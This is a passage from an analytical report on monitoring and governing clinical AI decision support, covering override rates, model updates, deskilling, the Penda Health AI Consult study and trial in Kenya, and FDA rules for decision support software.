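If a clinic counts an output as right when the doctor accepts it, as many will be tempted to do, the system's apparent accuracy will rise whenever doctors accept more outputs, including wrong ones. The earlier reviewer sees 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so the system's accuracy would appear to be 87.5%. If she becomes careless and accepts 90% of the wrong ones too, its apparent accuracy rises to 90%.

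Three other checks avoid this, and each can detect something the others miss.

**Blinded expert review.** Each month an expert judges a random sample of cases, including some for which the system produced no output. The expert sees the record as it stood just before the output appeared, but not the output, the doctor's decision or what happened next. If the system drafted the visit note, the expert also needs the recording or transcript, because otherwise the expert would be judging the system against its own account of the visit. Suppose the system normally errs in 5% of cases, and the clinic investigates whenever a sample of 200 contains 16 or more errors. The clinic would detect a doubling of the error rate in about 86% of months and have a false alarm roughly once every two years. At three minutes a case, the review takes ten hours a month.

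The clinic keeps a fixed set of held-out test cases with agreed answers, never shows them to the vendor, and reruns them every month. If the score changes by more than the model's usual variation between runs, the system has changed. If errors in live use increase while the score stays the same, the more likely cause is a change in the patients, the data or the way doctors write notes. The clinic needs to update the answers when guidelines change.

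In a silent comparison run, a second version of the system processes live cases with its outputs hidden. This is most useful when a vendor offers an update.

Signals that are easier to collect can show where to look first. Okunola lists changes in the system's inputs and outputs. For instance, a sudden drop in the share of patients with a recent kidney result might mean that the link to the laboratory has failed. Okunola also notes that such indirect measures may miss drift that affects patients. When outcomes take a long time to appear, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier one, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

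### Reading an override rate

Override rates are popular because software can count overrides without an expert. Dinc and Ardic's *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* includes the rates in operational monitoring, along with the number of alerts and unusual patterns of action. The table shows how little information the rate provides by itself. Each row describes 1,000 outputs.

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Override rate | Wrong ones accepted |
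|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 30 | 95 | 12.5% | 20 |
| Better outputs | 10 | 6 | 99 | 10.5% | 4 |
| Less careful review | 50 | 10 | 95 | 10.5% | 40 |
| Worse outputs | 100 | 60 | 90 | 15% | 40 |
| More vigilant review | 50 | 45 | 105 | 15% | 5 |

The same fall in the override rate can accompany either a fivefold drop in accepted errors or a doubling of them, and a rise is just as ambiguous. Even when the system makes 80% fewer errors, the rate falls by only two points, because most overrides in this example reject correct outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives other explanations for a rate near zero, including simple cases and a workflow that leaves no opportunity to disagree.

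To tell the rows apart, the clinic can have experts judge a sample of accepted outputs under the same blinding. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find about one wrong output if the system had improved and about nine if the reviewers had become careless. They would also expect about nine if the system had got worse, but then the held-out score would probably have dropped and the override rate risen. Planted errors measure vigilance more directly, since the clinic knows exactly how many wrong outputs the reviewers saw.

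The reasons doctors record for overrides could also help, if they are more informative than "Will monitor". For example, if doctors explain ten overrides with "patient already under a specialist elsewhere", the system is probably missing a data source.

### Replacing the model

Products built on LLMs may get a new underlying model several times a year, and an update that improves average performance can still make some cases worse. In the comparison of two versions of mammography software, the newer one gave its top score to a net 64 more of every 1,000 cancers that radiologists had detected. It could have gained 64 and lost none, or gained 94 and lost 30. The study used past images, so it doesn't show how radiologists would have responded to the change. In Shanghai, the revised rule for a nasal spray sharply changed what a system flagged in live use, though this was an update to a rule,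 not a model.

A silent comparison can find the cases that an update makes worse without taking too much of experts' time, because they have to read only the cases on which the versions disagree. Suppose the old and new versions give the same advice in 940 of 1,000 cases. Of the other 60, the new version is right in 35, the old one in 15 and neither in 10. The update is better overall, but the clinic should closely read the 15 cases that only the old version got right. If most of them involve patients with reduced kidney function, the clinic might accept the update and switch off proposals for those patients. The comparison doesn't catch cases in which both versions give the same wrong advice, which is one reason to continue the random sample.

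Several things around the model need retesting as well:

- **Instructions.** GPT-5's score on the MEDEC test depended heavily on how its instructions were worded, so wording tuned for the old model may hold the new one back.
- **Thresholds.** If the clinic shows only outputs with at least 80% confidence, a more self-assured model will get more of its wrong answers onto the screen.
- **Rewording and patient groups.** Good results for the old version on either of these do not carry over automatically.
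- **Reviewers.** Doctors who have learned that the old version was bad at children's doses may keep distrusting those and overlook whatever the new version is bad at.

A predetermined change control plan settles part of this in advance. In it, the manufacturer of a medical device describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. *Clinical Domain* lists the FDA's guidance on these plans among the rules that institutions should already have built into their AI governance. Retraining on newer records fits this format well. Replacing one LLM with another is harder to describe beforehand, since nobody yet knows how a future model will fail.

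The manufacturer's tests also don't cover a particular clinic's thresholds, records and reviewers, so the clinic could ask for a contract that fixes the version, requires notice of any change, and keeps the old version available in case the new one performs poorly. According to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*, the American Medical Association will advocate annual reviews and regular audits of AI-driven clinical review tools, and a significant change to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines may trigger an audit. A guideline change warrants an audit because it can immediately make an unchanged system wrong.

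### Loss of skill

Reviewers can change as much as models do. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and after the software came into routine use. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjustment for other factors.

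The endoscopists may have come to depend on the marks and searched less carefully without them. But the comparison was not randomised, and the season or the mix of patients could have changed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. Scimex reports that the investigators stressed the limits of an observational study, and HMP Global Learning Network quotes them as concluding only that continuous exposure "might reduce" unassisted detection.

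However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats a later study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring about colonoscopy with this kind of software. Doctors could plausibly gain or lose skill, since marks on the screen can teach them what a flat polyp looks like but also lead them to stop searching. Loss of skill is still a risk worth measuring, and nobody has established how common it is.

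While the software is on, it may more than make up for a loss of unaided skill. In a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues, it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. But a doctor with weaker unaided skills is worse at finding what the software misses, and does even worse when it fails. In recommendation support, the whole review step relies on those skills.

*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes periodic audits of unassisted performance but says the right frequency is unknown. By the formula for trial size given earlier, a department would need about 820 unassisted examinations in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is feasible for a department but not for an individual doctor. Measuring a more common finding would allow a smaller audit. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*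 used the share of examinations that find any polyp of at least 5 mm, which Norway's national registry already records as a stand-in for adenomas.

### Narrowing, suspending and withdrawing the role

Liu and Liu, whose scale runs from A0 to A4, propose an "autonomy safety case", which links a system's authority to evidence from the place where it operates and to the remaining risks. When the conditions behind that authority fail, their controls allow for withholding, downgrading or suspending an action. For example, a system that has been preparing orders might go back to giving advice.

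*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* similarly proposes written criteria for reducing, renewing and ending an agent's authority, and a record that survives updates. It concerns agents that manage a patient's care over a long period, but the principle also applies to simpler systems. Neither proposal has been shown to make care safer. Their main attraction is that a clinic writes its rules before anything goes wrong, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result.

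An invented clinic's rules might look like this:

| What the clinic finds | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded review finds too many wrong proposals for children | Narrow: stop proposals for children, keep the rest | Clinical lead |
| Reviewers catch fewer than half of planted errors | Narrow: fewer outputs per doctor, or a second reviewer | Clinical lead |
| Laboratory results stop arriving, or the model changes without notice | Suspend the functions affected | Whoever is on duty |
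| A dangerous output that could recur | Suspend that function the same day | Any senior clinician |
| Errors stay above the limit after two attempts to fix them, or a proper comparison finds no benefit | Withdraw | Safety committee |

In this scheme, one person can suspend a function, but only the committee should be able to restore it, and only with new evidence that the fault is gone. The department that saves time with the system shouldn't decide alone whether to keep it. The American Medical Association's framework, as Kallur describes it, would assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. On that basis, the vendor is responsible for announcing changes to the model, and the clinic is responsible for acting on the results of its own checks.

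Suspending a system can also harm patients, who lose whatever benefit it brings. In the earlier example of prescription warnings, the system prevented about four injuries a year on balance. Suspending it would therefore lead to about one extra injury for every three months without it, provided doctors still check as well as they did before it arrived. That risk is low enough for the clinic to suspend the warnings on a fairly weak suspicion. The filter that reduced 10,000 patient messages to 200 is harder to suspend, because reading all 10,000 takes 500 hours a month. A clinic that no longer has the staff for that cannot realistically switch the filter off. It needs a fallback, such as a looser setting, a keyword search or borrowed nurses, before it comes to depend on the filter.

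Clinicians also have to know that the system is off, so the prescription screen should show a clear warning that nobody has checked the order against the kidney results. The fixed rules for allergies and doses can stay on, since they don't depend on the model. Queues go back to order of arrival or sorting by a nurse, and doctors write their own letters.

All of this is easier for staff who have done it recently. A clinic could run one planned session a month without the AI and have a pharmacist reread the prescriptions the same day. The session would give doctors practice, test the fallback, and gradually build up the unassisted cases needed to audit their skills.

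## AI Consult in Kenya, from first version to randomised trial

AI Consult is the system with both an audit of live use and a randomised trial. It checks the notes of clinicians at Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics record more than 1,000 visits a day, and clinical officers handle most of them. Kenyan clinical officers have a three-year diploma and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. They diagnose and prescribe independently, often with no senior colleague to ask.

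### Reminders, then a button

Penda started with fixed rules, building decision trees into its electronic record in 2019 and 2020 to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from a baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. But the 40% is a national figure, and Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so nobody knows how much the reminders contributed. The reminders also covered only a small part of what clinicians see in primary care.

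The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, used an OpenAI model to comment on any kind of visit. The clinician clicked a button, chose the type of feedback she wanted, and received a block of text. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians rated about a third of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

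The tool gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button. Some pressed it only when a case seemed hard, so the tool could not help a clinician who was confident and wrong. Obong'o and colleagues therefore recommended looking for alternatives to advice on request. Clinicians also lost some trust in the tool when it suggested drugs that were unavailable in Kenya or mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

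### No unsafe outputs among 99

Early in that first rollout, Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly selected cases, scoring each output from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case had too little documentation to judge. Of the other 99 outputs, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, so the team counted none as unsafe. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the true rate of unsafe outputs could still be as high as about 3%. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a 3% rate would mean about 12,000 unsafe outputs a year if clinicians used the tool at every visit.

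A larger review found a rate well above that bound. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 outputs (7.8%), including 37 (2.5%) that raised major safety concerns.

If the true rate was 7.8%, a random sample of 99 outputs would contain no harmful ones only about once in 3,000 attempts, so chance is a poor explanation for the clean audit. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. They may also have seen different kinds of output, since the larger review covered only the longest of the available response types. About 8% of such samples would contain no major concerns, so Penda's team could have judged serious dangers correctly and still found none.

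The 7.8% may also be too high. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, and when the investigators reviewed the major cases again, they found that many were judgement calls. In most of them the tool had left a problem uncorrected, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's note.

That detail also affects the review's most worrying result, that clinicians wholly or partly followed 58% of the harmful advice (67 of 115 cases) but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. But when the tool endorses a mistake, a clinician counts as following it if she changes nothing, whereas she counts as following beneficial advice only if she edits her note. Clinicians made no change in response to the tool in 62% of all the visits, so some of the gap may reflect inertia rather than a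 preference for bad advice.

Penda decided to expand before it had these results. It advertised for the reviewers on 30 January 2025, the same day it began giving a redesigned AI Consult to half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues say that the small audit and the tool's design, which leaves all final decisions to clinicians, helped give Penda's leaders the confidence to go ahead. The audit covered the old version, although Penda's staff had extensively tested the new one themselves.

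### Checking every visit in the background

The 2025 version does not wait for a question. It sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication) and moves to another. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- **Green:** a tick, meaning that the model has no concerns.
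- **Yellow:** a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing, although she may then leave her plan as it is.

Penda tried other triggers first. One design checked the notes only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Another design checked the notes again each time the clinician acknowledged a red alert. If the note was unfinished, that check could set off another red alert, and acknowledging that one could set off a third.

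Penda set the thresholds mainly through the wording of the instructions, which include examples of red, yellow and green responses. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because the diagnosis depends on them. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts. These alerts were not unreasonable, but to act on all of them, Penda's clinicians would have had to drastically change how they write notes, and too many pop-ups would have caused alert fatigue. Penda therefore made the threshold for gaps in the history more lenient.

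With the green tick, clinicians no longer had to wait to see whether a warning was coming. But it can also lead them to treat the absence of a warning as approval, and the ratings described below suggest that they shouldn't.

Delays appeared only in live use, when many clinicians worked at once and responses slowed so much that the advice arrived too late. Penda's staff discovered this by watching clinicians at every clinic. Engineers brought the average response time under three seconds. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to slower models that reason at length before answering, because a better answer is of little use if it arrives after the patient has left.

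### The "left in red" rate

For clinicians without access, AI Consult ran silently, which let Penda compare what the tool flagged in both groups.

The main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the model checks the new text and will probably return yellow or green. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts was making little difference. Early in the rollout, red alerts did not display reliably, so some clinicians were not seeing them.

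Penda then improved the software and began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool, managers contacted clinicians about their use of it, and each clinician with access received their own left-in-red rate and a ranking against peers. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the group with access and stayed at about 40% in the group without. The share of visits whose *first* response was red also fell with access, from 45% to 35%, but stayed at 45% to 50% without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

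That is plausible, but clinicians could also have learned to write notes that avoid red alerts. A ranking makes this more likely. It also gives clinicians a reason to accept wrong alerts during review, because rightly rejecting a red alert worsens their score. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even after the note recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. To improve her ranking, she would have had to change a sound prescription or find wording that avoided the alert.

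The colours do carry some information. Physicians who did not see them rated a sample of visits, and the share with a clinically meaningful error differed by the final colour for that category:

| Final colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours did not help identify errors in the choice of tests, which occurred in about 30% of visits whatever the colour. A third of the visits that ended in green for treatment still contained a treatment error, at least by the raters' strict standard.

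### The study of 39,849 visits

The same ratings supplied the main results of the 2025 study, which ran at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April. Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to.

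From March, when the coaching was under way, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The published figures work out to diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

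When two raters assessed the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained a treatment error, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference between groups than to create one, so this is only a weak reason to doubt the result.

A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes, which the tool had helped to improve. Suppose two clinicians each ask a mother whether her feverish baby is still feeding, but only the one with AI Consult gets a prompt to write down the answer. Both give the same care, but the one without the tool appears to have made an error. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Errors in history-taking fell the most, by 32%, as one would expect if clinicians were mainly writing more down.

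Better note-writing probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because raters also found fewer wrong medications, and the record shows what was prescribed regardless of how well the note is written. But when GPT-4.1 rated the same kinds of notes, it found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with the physicians' 13%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' notes may have become better suited to rating by a language model, because one had been checking them throughout.

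OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physician raters. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and most of the others worked at Penda. Hiding the groups from the raters limits how far these interests could have affected the scores, but the interests could still have affected the choice of measures and the presentation of results. In *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), OpenAI writes that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor". The alerts that clinicians ignored support that view, but the errors in visits that ended in green count against it.

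Patients did not clearly benefit. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls. Visits in the AI group took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. At 1,000 visits a day, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would take about 57 hours of clinicians' time each day.

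### Two deaths and twelve safety reports

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the non-AI group. Reviewers found no case where the tool's advice caused harm. In three cases the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one where a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have taken.

Two of the reports concerned deaths. In one, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse saw a clinician without access to the tool. AI Consult was running silently, so nobody saw its several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The case is a severe example of the ethical problem with silent trials, which hide warnings that might help patients. Someone outside the care team could probably have read the hidden red alerts each day, though it would have been a lot of work, since the comparison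 group had about 240 study visits a day and 40% of them ended with a red alert.

The other death was of an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. It produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. The study could not establish whether the clinician ignored these alerts, because the visit took place early in the rollout, when red alerts did not display reliably and the software did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them. Sofi, in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, nevertheless writes that they were ignored.

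### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a larger trial of patient outcomes began at all 16 clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, reports the results. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed 9,347 of them. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the investigators held stock options in Penda.

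The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is therefore that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the interval also includes no effect and an increase of up to 8%.

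The panel also rated 2,000 notes, and the odds of a higher rating for diagnosis and treatment plan were about 70% greater in the AI group. As in the earlier study, the tool had influenced the notes, and this time clinicians could copy its suggestions straight into them. Outcomes that depend less on wording differed little between the groups. Among the patients with fever whom the investigators checked, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

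One encouraging result was that the model cost 4 US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower after adjustment. The investigators had not planned that comparison in advance, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### Why the crude and adjusted results disagree

The raw counts slightly favour the clinicians without the tool, while the adjusted result favours those with it, most likely because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the figures were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24. The 2025 rollout had split clinicians evenly within each clinic, but the trial's report describes no such balancing.

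This can reverse a result. In an invented example with two clinics, patients at clinic A are sicker, and most of them see clinicians who have the tool.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 35 of 1,400 (2.5%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse in the total, because more of its patients come from the clinic where failure is common. Adjustment largely removes this distortion by comparing clinicians who work at the same clinic. It also accounts for differences between individual clinicians, some of whom may have seen far more patients than others. This explanation fits the published figures, but it is unconfirmed because the trial's report doesn't list the failures at each clinic.

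The adjusted result is the better estimate, but it needs careful wording because eight more patients had a treatment failure in the AI group than in the comparison group. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. A reader would naturally take this to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had a treatment failure.

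The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it looks. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, and each clinic had so few failures that most of the estimates would lean the same way as the average even if the clinics' own data were mixed.

### What the trial could not detect

The investigators designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That was a lot to expect from a tool that only gives advice, in clinics that already audited their own care. A trial would need about 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 23% reduction in the odds of treatment failure. This estimate uses the formula given earlier and this trial's allowance for similarity among patients of the same clinician. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, gave Michigan Public a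 figure of about 139,000. He was probably thinking of hospital admissions and deaths, for which the trial's report says more than 100,000 patients would be needed.

Those serious events were rare, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial does not rule out that the tool nearly doubles the odds of admission or death. According to the report's abstract, the assistance "was safe", but the lack of a difference does not prove equal safety, as the report's discussion acknowledges. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts the better ratings in its headline, although they were a secondary outcome.

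The trial is more informative about treatment failure. The estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, as is a large harm that appears within two weeks.

Several features of the trial could have hidden part of a real benefit. The comparison group probably included clinicians who had used AI Consult until four days before the trial began, and they would have kept whatever they had learned from it. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool. In the 2025 study, the reduction in treatment errors became clear only after Penda's coaching began.

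The outcome measure may also have missed some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, he would have gone home, and if he had seemed well two weeks later, the trial might never have counted the missed diagnosis.

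Good advice to clinicians can make patients less satisfied in the short run. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the drugs they wanted. A tool that stops unnecessary antibiotics could therefore lead more patients to come back with the same cough, and some of those visits might count as treatment failures.

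### A thousand red alerts

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 918 to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

The counts in the trial's flow diagram imply this breakdown:

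| Clinician's response | Alerts | Panel judged it justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Only 15 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who did everything the alert recommended. In the other 701, clinicians set aside at least part of the advice without a reason the panel accepted. Rejecting good advice was a far more common problem here than automation bias, even though clinicians had to acknowledge each alert.

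The 71.6% figure probably overstates how often clinicians were wrong. The panel knew what the tool had advised and judged the clinician's response against it, which favours the tool. The panel also worked from the records, which might not mention that a drug was out of stock or that the patient could not afford a test. An "unjustified" response was not necessarily harmful, since the tool also issues red alerts for missing information. A clinician who corrects the dose but doesn't write down the patient's temperature has only partly followed the advice.

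Even so, the low adherence may help explain why the trial found no clear benefit. If clinicians had followed every alert, they would have accepted the 42 bad ones too, so the aim should be to get them to accept more of the good ones. Coaching might achieve that, but the ranking by left-in-red rate rewards clearing any alert, good or bad.

The 4.2% also matters more as use expands. If Penda used the tool in all of its 400,000 visits a year, and 35% of them produced one red alert, there would be about 140,000 red alerts a year. Nearly 6,000 of those would be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and clinicians would have to recognise them among the other 134,000.

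## What the law requires and who is liable

If a clinician follows an unsafe alert like the ones in Kenya and a patient is hurt, both device regulation and liability law may apply. Device regulation determines what a developer has to show before selling a system, and liability law determines who pays after an injury. In the United States, much recommendation support falls outside device regulation because a clinician can check the output, but being able to check it also makes the clinician an obvious person to sue.

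### Four conditions in US law

In 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software has to meet four conditions, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
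2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or general, such as a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA applies these conditions to each function separately, so one product can contain both regulated and unregulated functions. Software that advises patients fails the third condition, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

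The boundary between the first two conditions depends partly on how often a device measures something. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA also treats a series of blood tests over 24 hours as a pattern when software uses them to estimate the size of a heart attack. The two kidney results in the knee visit, taken months apart, are presumably medical information.

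### Software that offers one answer

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a clinician one specific answer instead of a list of options counted as a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the guidance imposed limits that Congress had not written into the law.

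Under the January 2026 guidance, software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the device requirements. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the change "a bit confusing", with some reason, because such software is still legally a device. The FDA could reverse its choice without a new law.

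According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the FDA does not explain how it will decide that only one option is appropriate. The agency's examples suggest that it will interpret this condition loosely. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although doctors can often choose between several.

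DLA Piper (2026) sorts the limits on this leniency into three groups: time-sensitive predictions, analysis of certain images, and data that nobody can verify from well-accepted sources. For example, the leniency can cover a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

### Reviewing the basis

The fourth condition is the part of US device law closest to the review step. The FDA recommends that developers state the software's intended users and patients, what information it needs, and, in plain language, how they built and tested it. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and any missing or unexpected data. In one example the FDA considers acceptable, a list of treatments for kidney failure comes with an explanation of how the patient matches the guideline's criteria and a notice if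 expected information is missing from the record.

In one example in the guidance, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device because clinicians cannot see what information it used, how independent the test data were from the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. It is a device even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, the decision is not urgent, and the clinicians have the time and training to assess the studies behind the recommendations.

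This condition may be hard for LLMs to meet. A developer can name the guideline behind a fixed rule, but usually cannot trace an LLM's advice to particular sources in its training data. A tool that retrieves and quotes a guideline comes closer to meeting the condition, although its answer may not be based on the quoted text. The FDA does not exclude AI methods, and asks developers to describe them in a way that suits the user.

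The condition mainly concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do, rather than what they do with it. A system that displays the kidney result could meet it even if doctors approved every output within three seconds. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing, but does not require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

### Urgent decisions and automation bias

Law firms described the FDA's treatment of urgent decisions differently. The analysis in the National Law Review found that the agency had removed most of the language under which time-critical software failed the third condition, but left it in at least one place, perhaps by mistake. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can trigger oversight.

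The FDA settled the question when it reissued the guidance on 29 January, 23 days after the first version. It describes the revision as a minor correction that deletes the leftover reference. The guidance now treats urgency as part of the fourth condition. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet that condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendation. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explained the change in March in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*.

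Software for urgent decisions is therefore still a device. The change also explains why the FDA gives no leniency to an urgent tool with a single recommendation, since it overlooks only a failure of the third condition.

The FDA also considers automation bias under the fourth condition rather than in a separate test. Its definition covers both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared, so it includes a doctor who assumes an unflagged prescription is safe. The agency considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when it judges whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

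### A proposal, a warning and a triage flag

The table applies the conditions to three functions of recommendation support.

| Condition | Paracetamol instead of naproxen | Warning about naproxen and the kidney result | Flag for a suspected stroke on a brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No analysis of images or signals | Met | Met | Not met |
| 2. Uses medical information | Met | Met | Not met |
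| 3. Recommends without directing | Met by a list, not by a single answer | Met | Not met |
| 4. Basis open to review | Met if the screen shows enough | Met if the screen shows enough | Not met, because it is urgent |

The treatment proposal has the least certain legal status. Paracetamol is not the only possible treatment for a painful knee, so a system that offers nothing else might not qualify for the FDA's leniency. A short list that included an exercise programme would be legally safer and probably more useful to the doctor. A pre-filled order is harder to classify. The FDA accepts sets of orders for a clinician to choose from, but a single order ready to sign is more automated, and the agency takes the level of automation into account.

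The mismatch warning closely resembles one of the FDA's examples, in which software flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. That function is not a device if it also meets the fourth condition. But software that uses a patient's symptoms and digoxin level to detect poisoning and recommend the antidote is a device, because it gives a specific, urgent answer.
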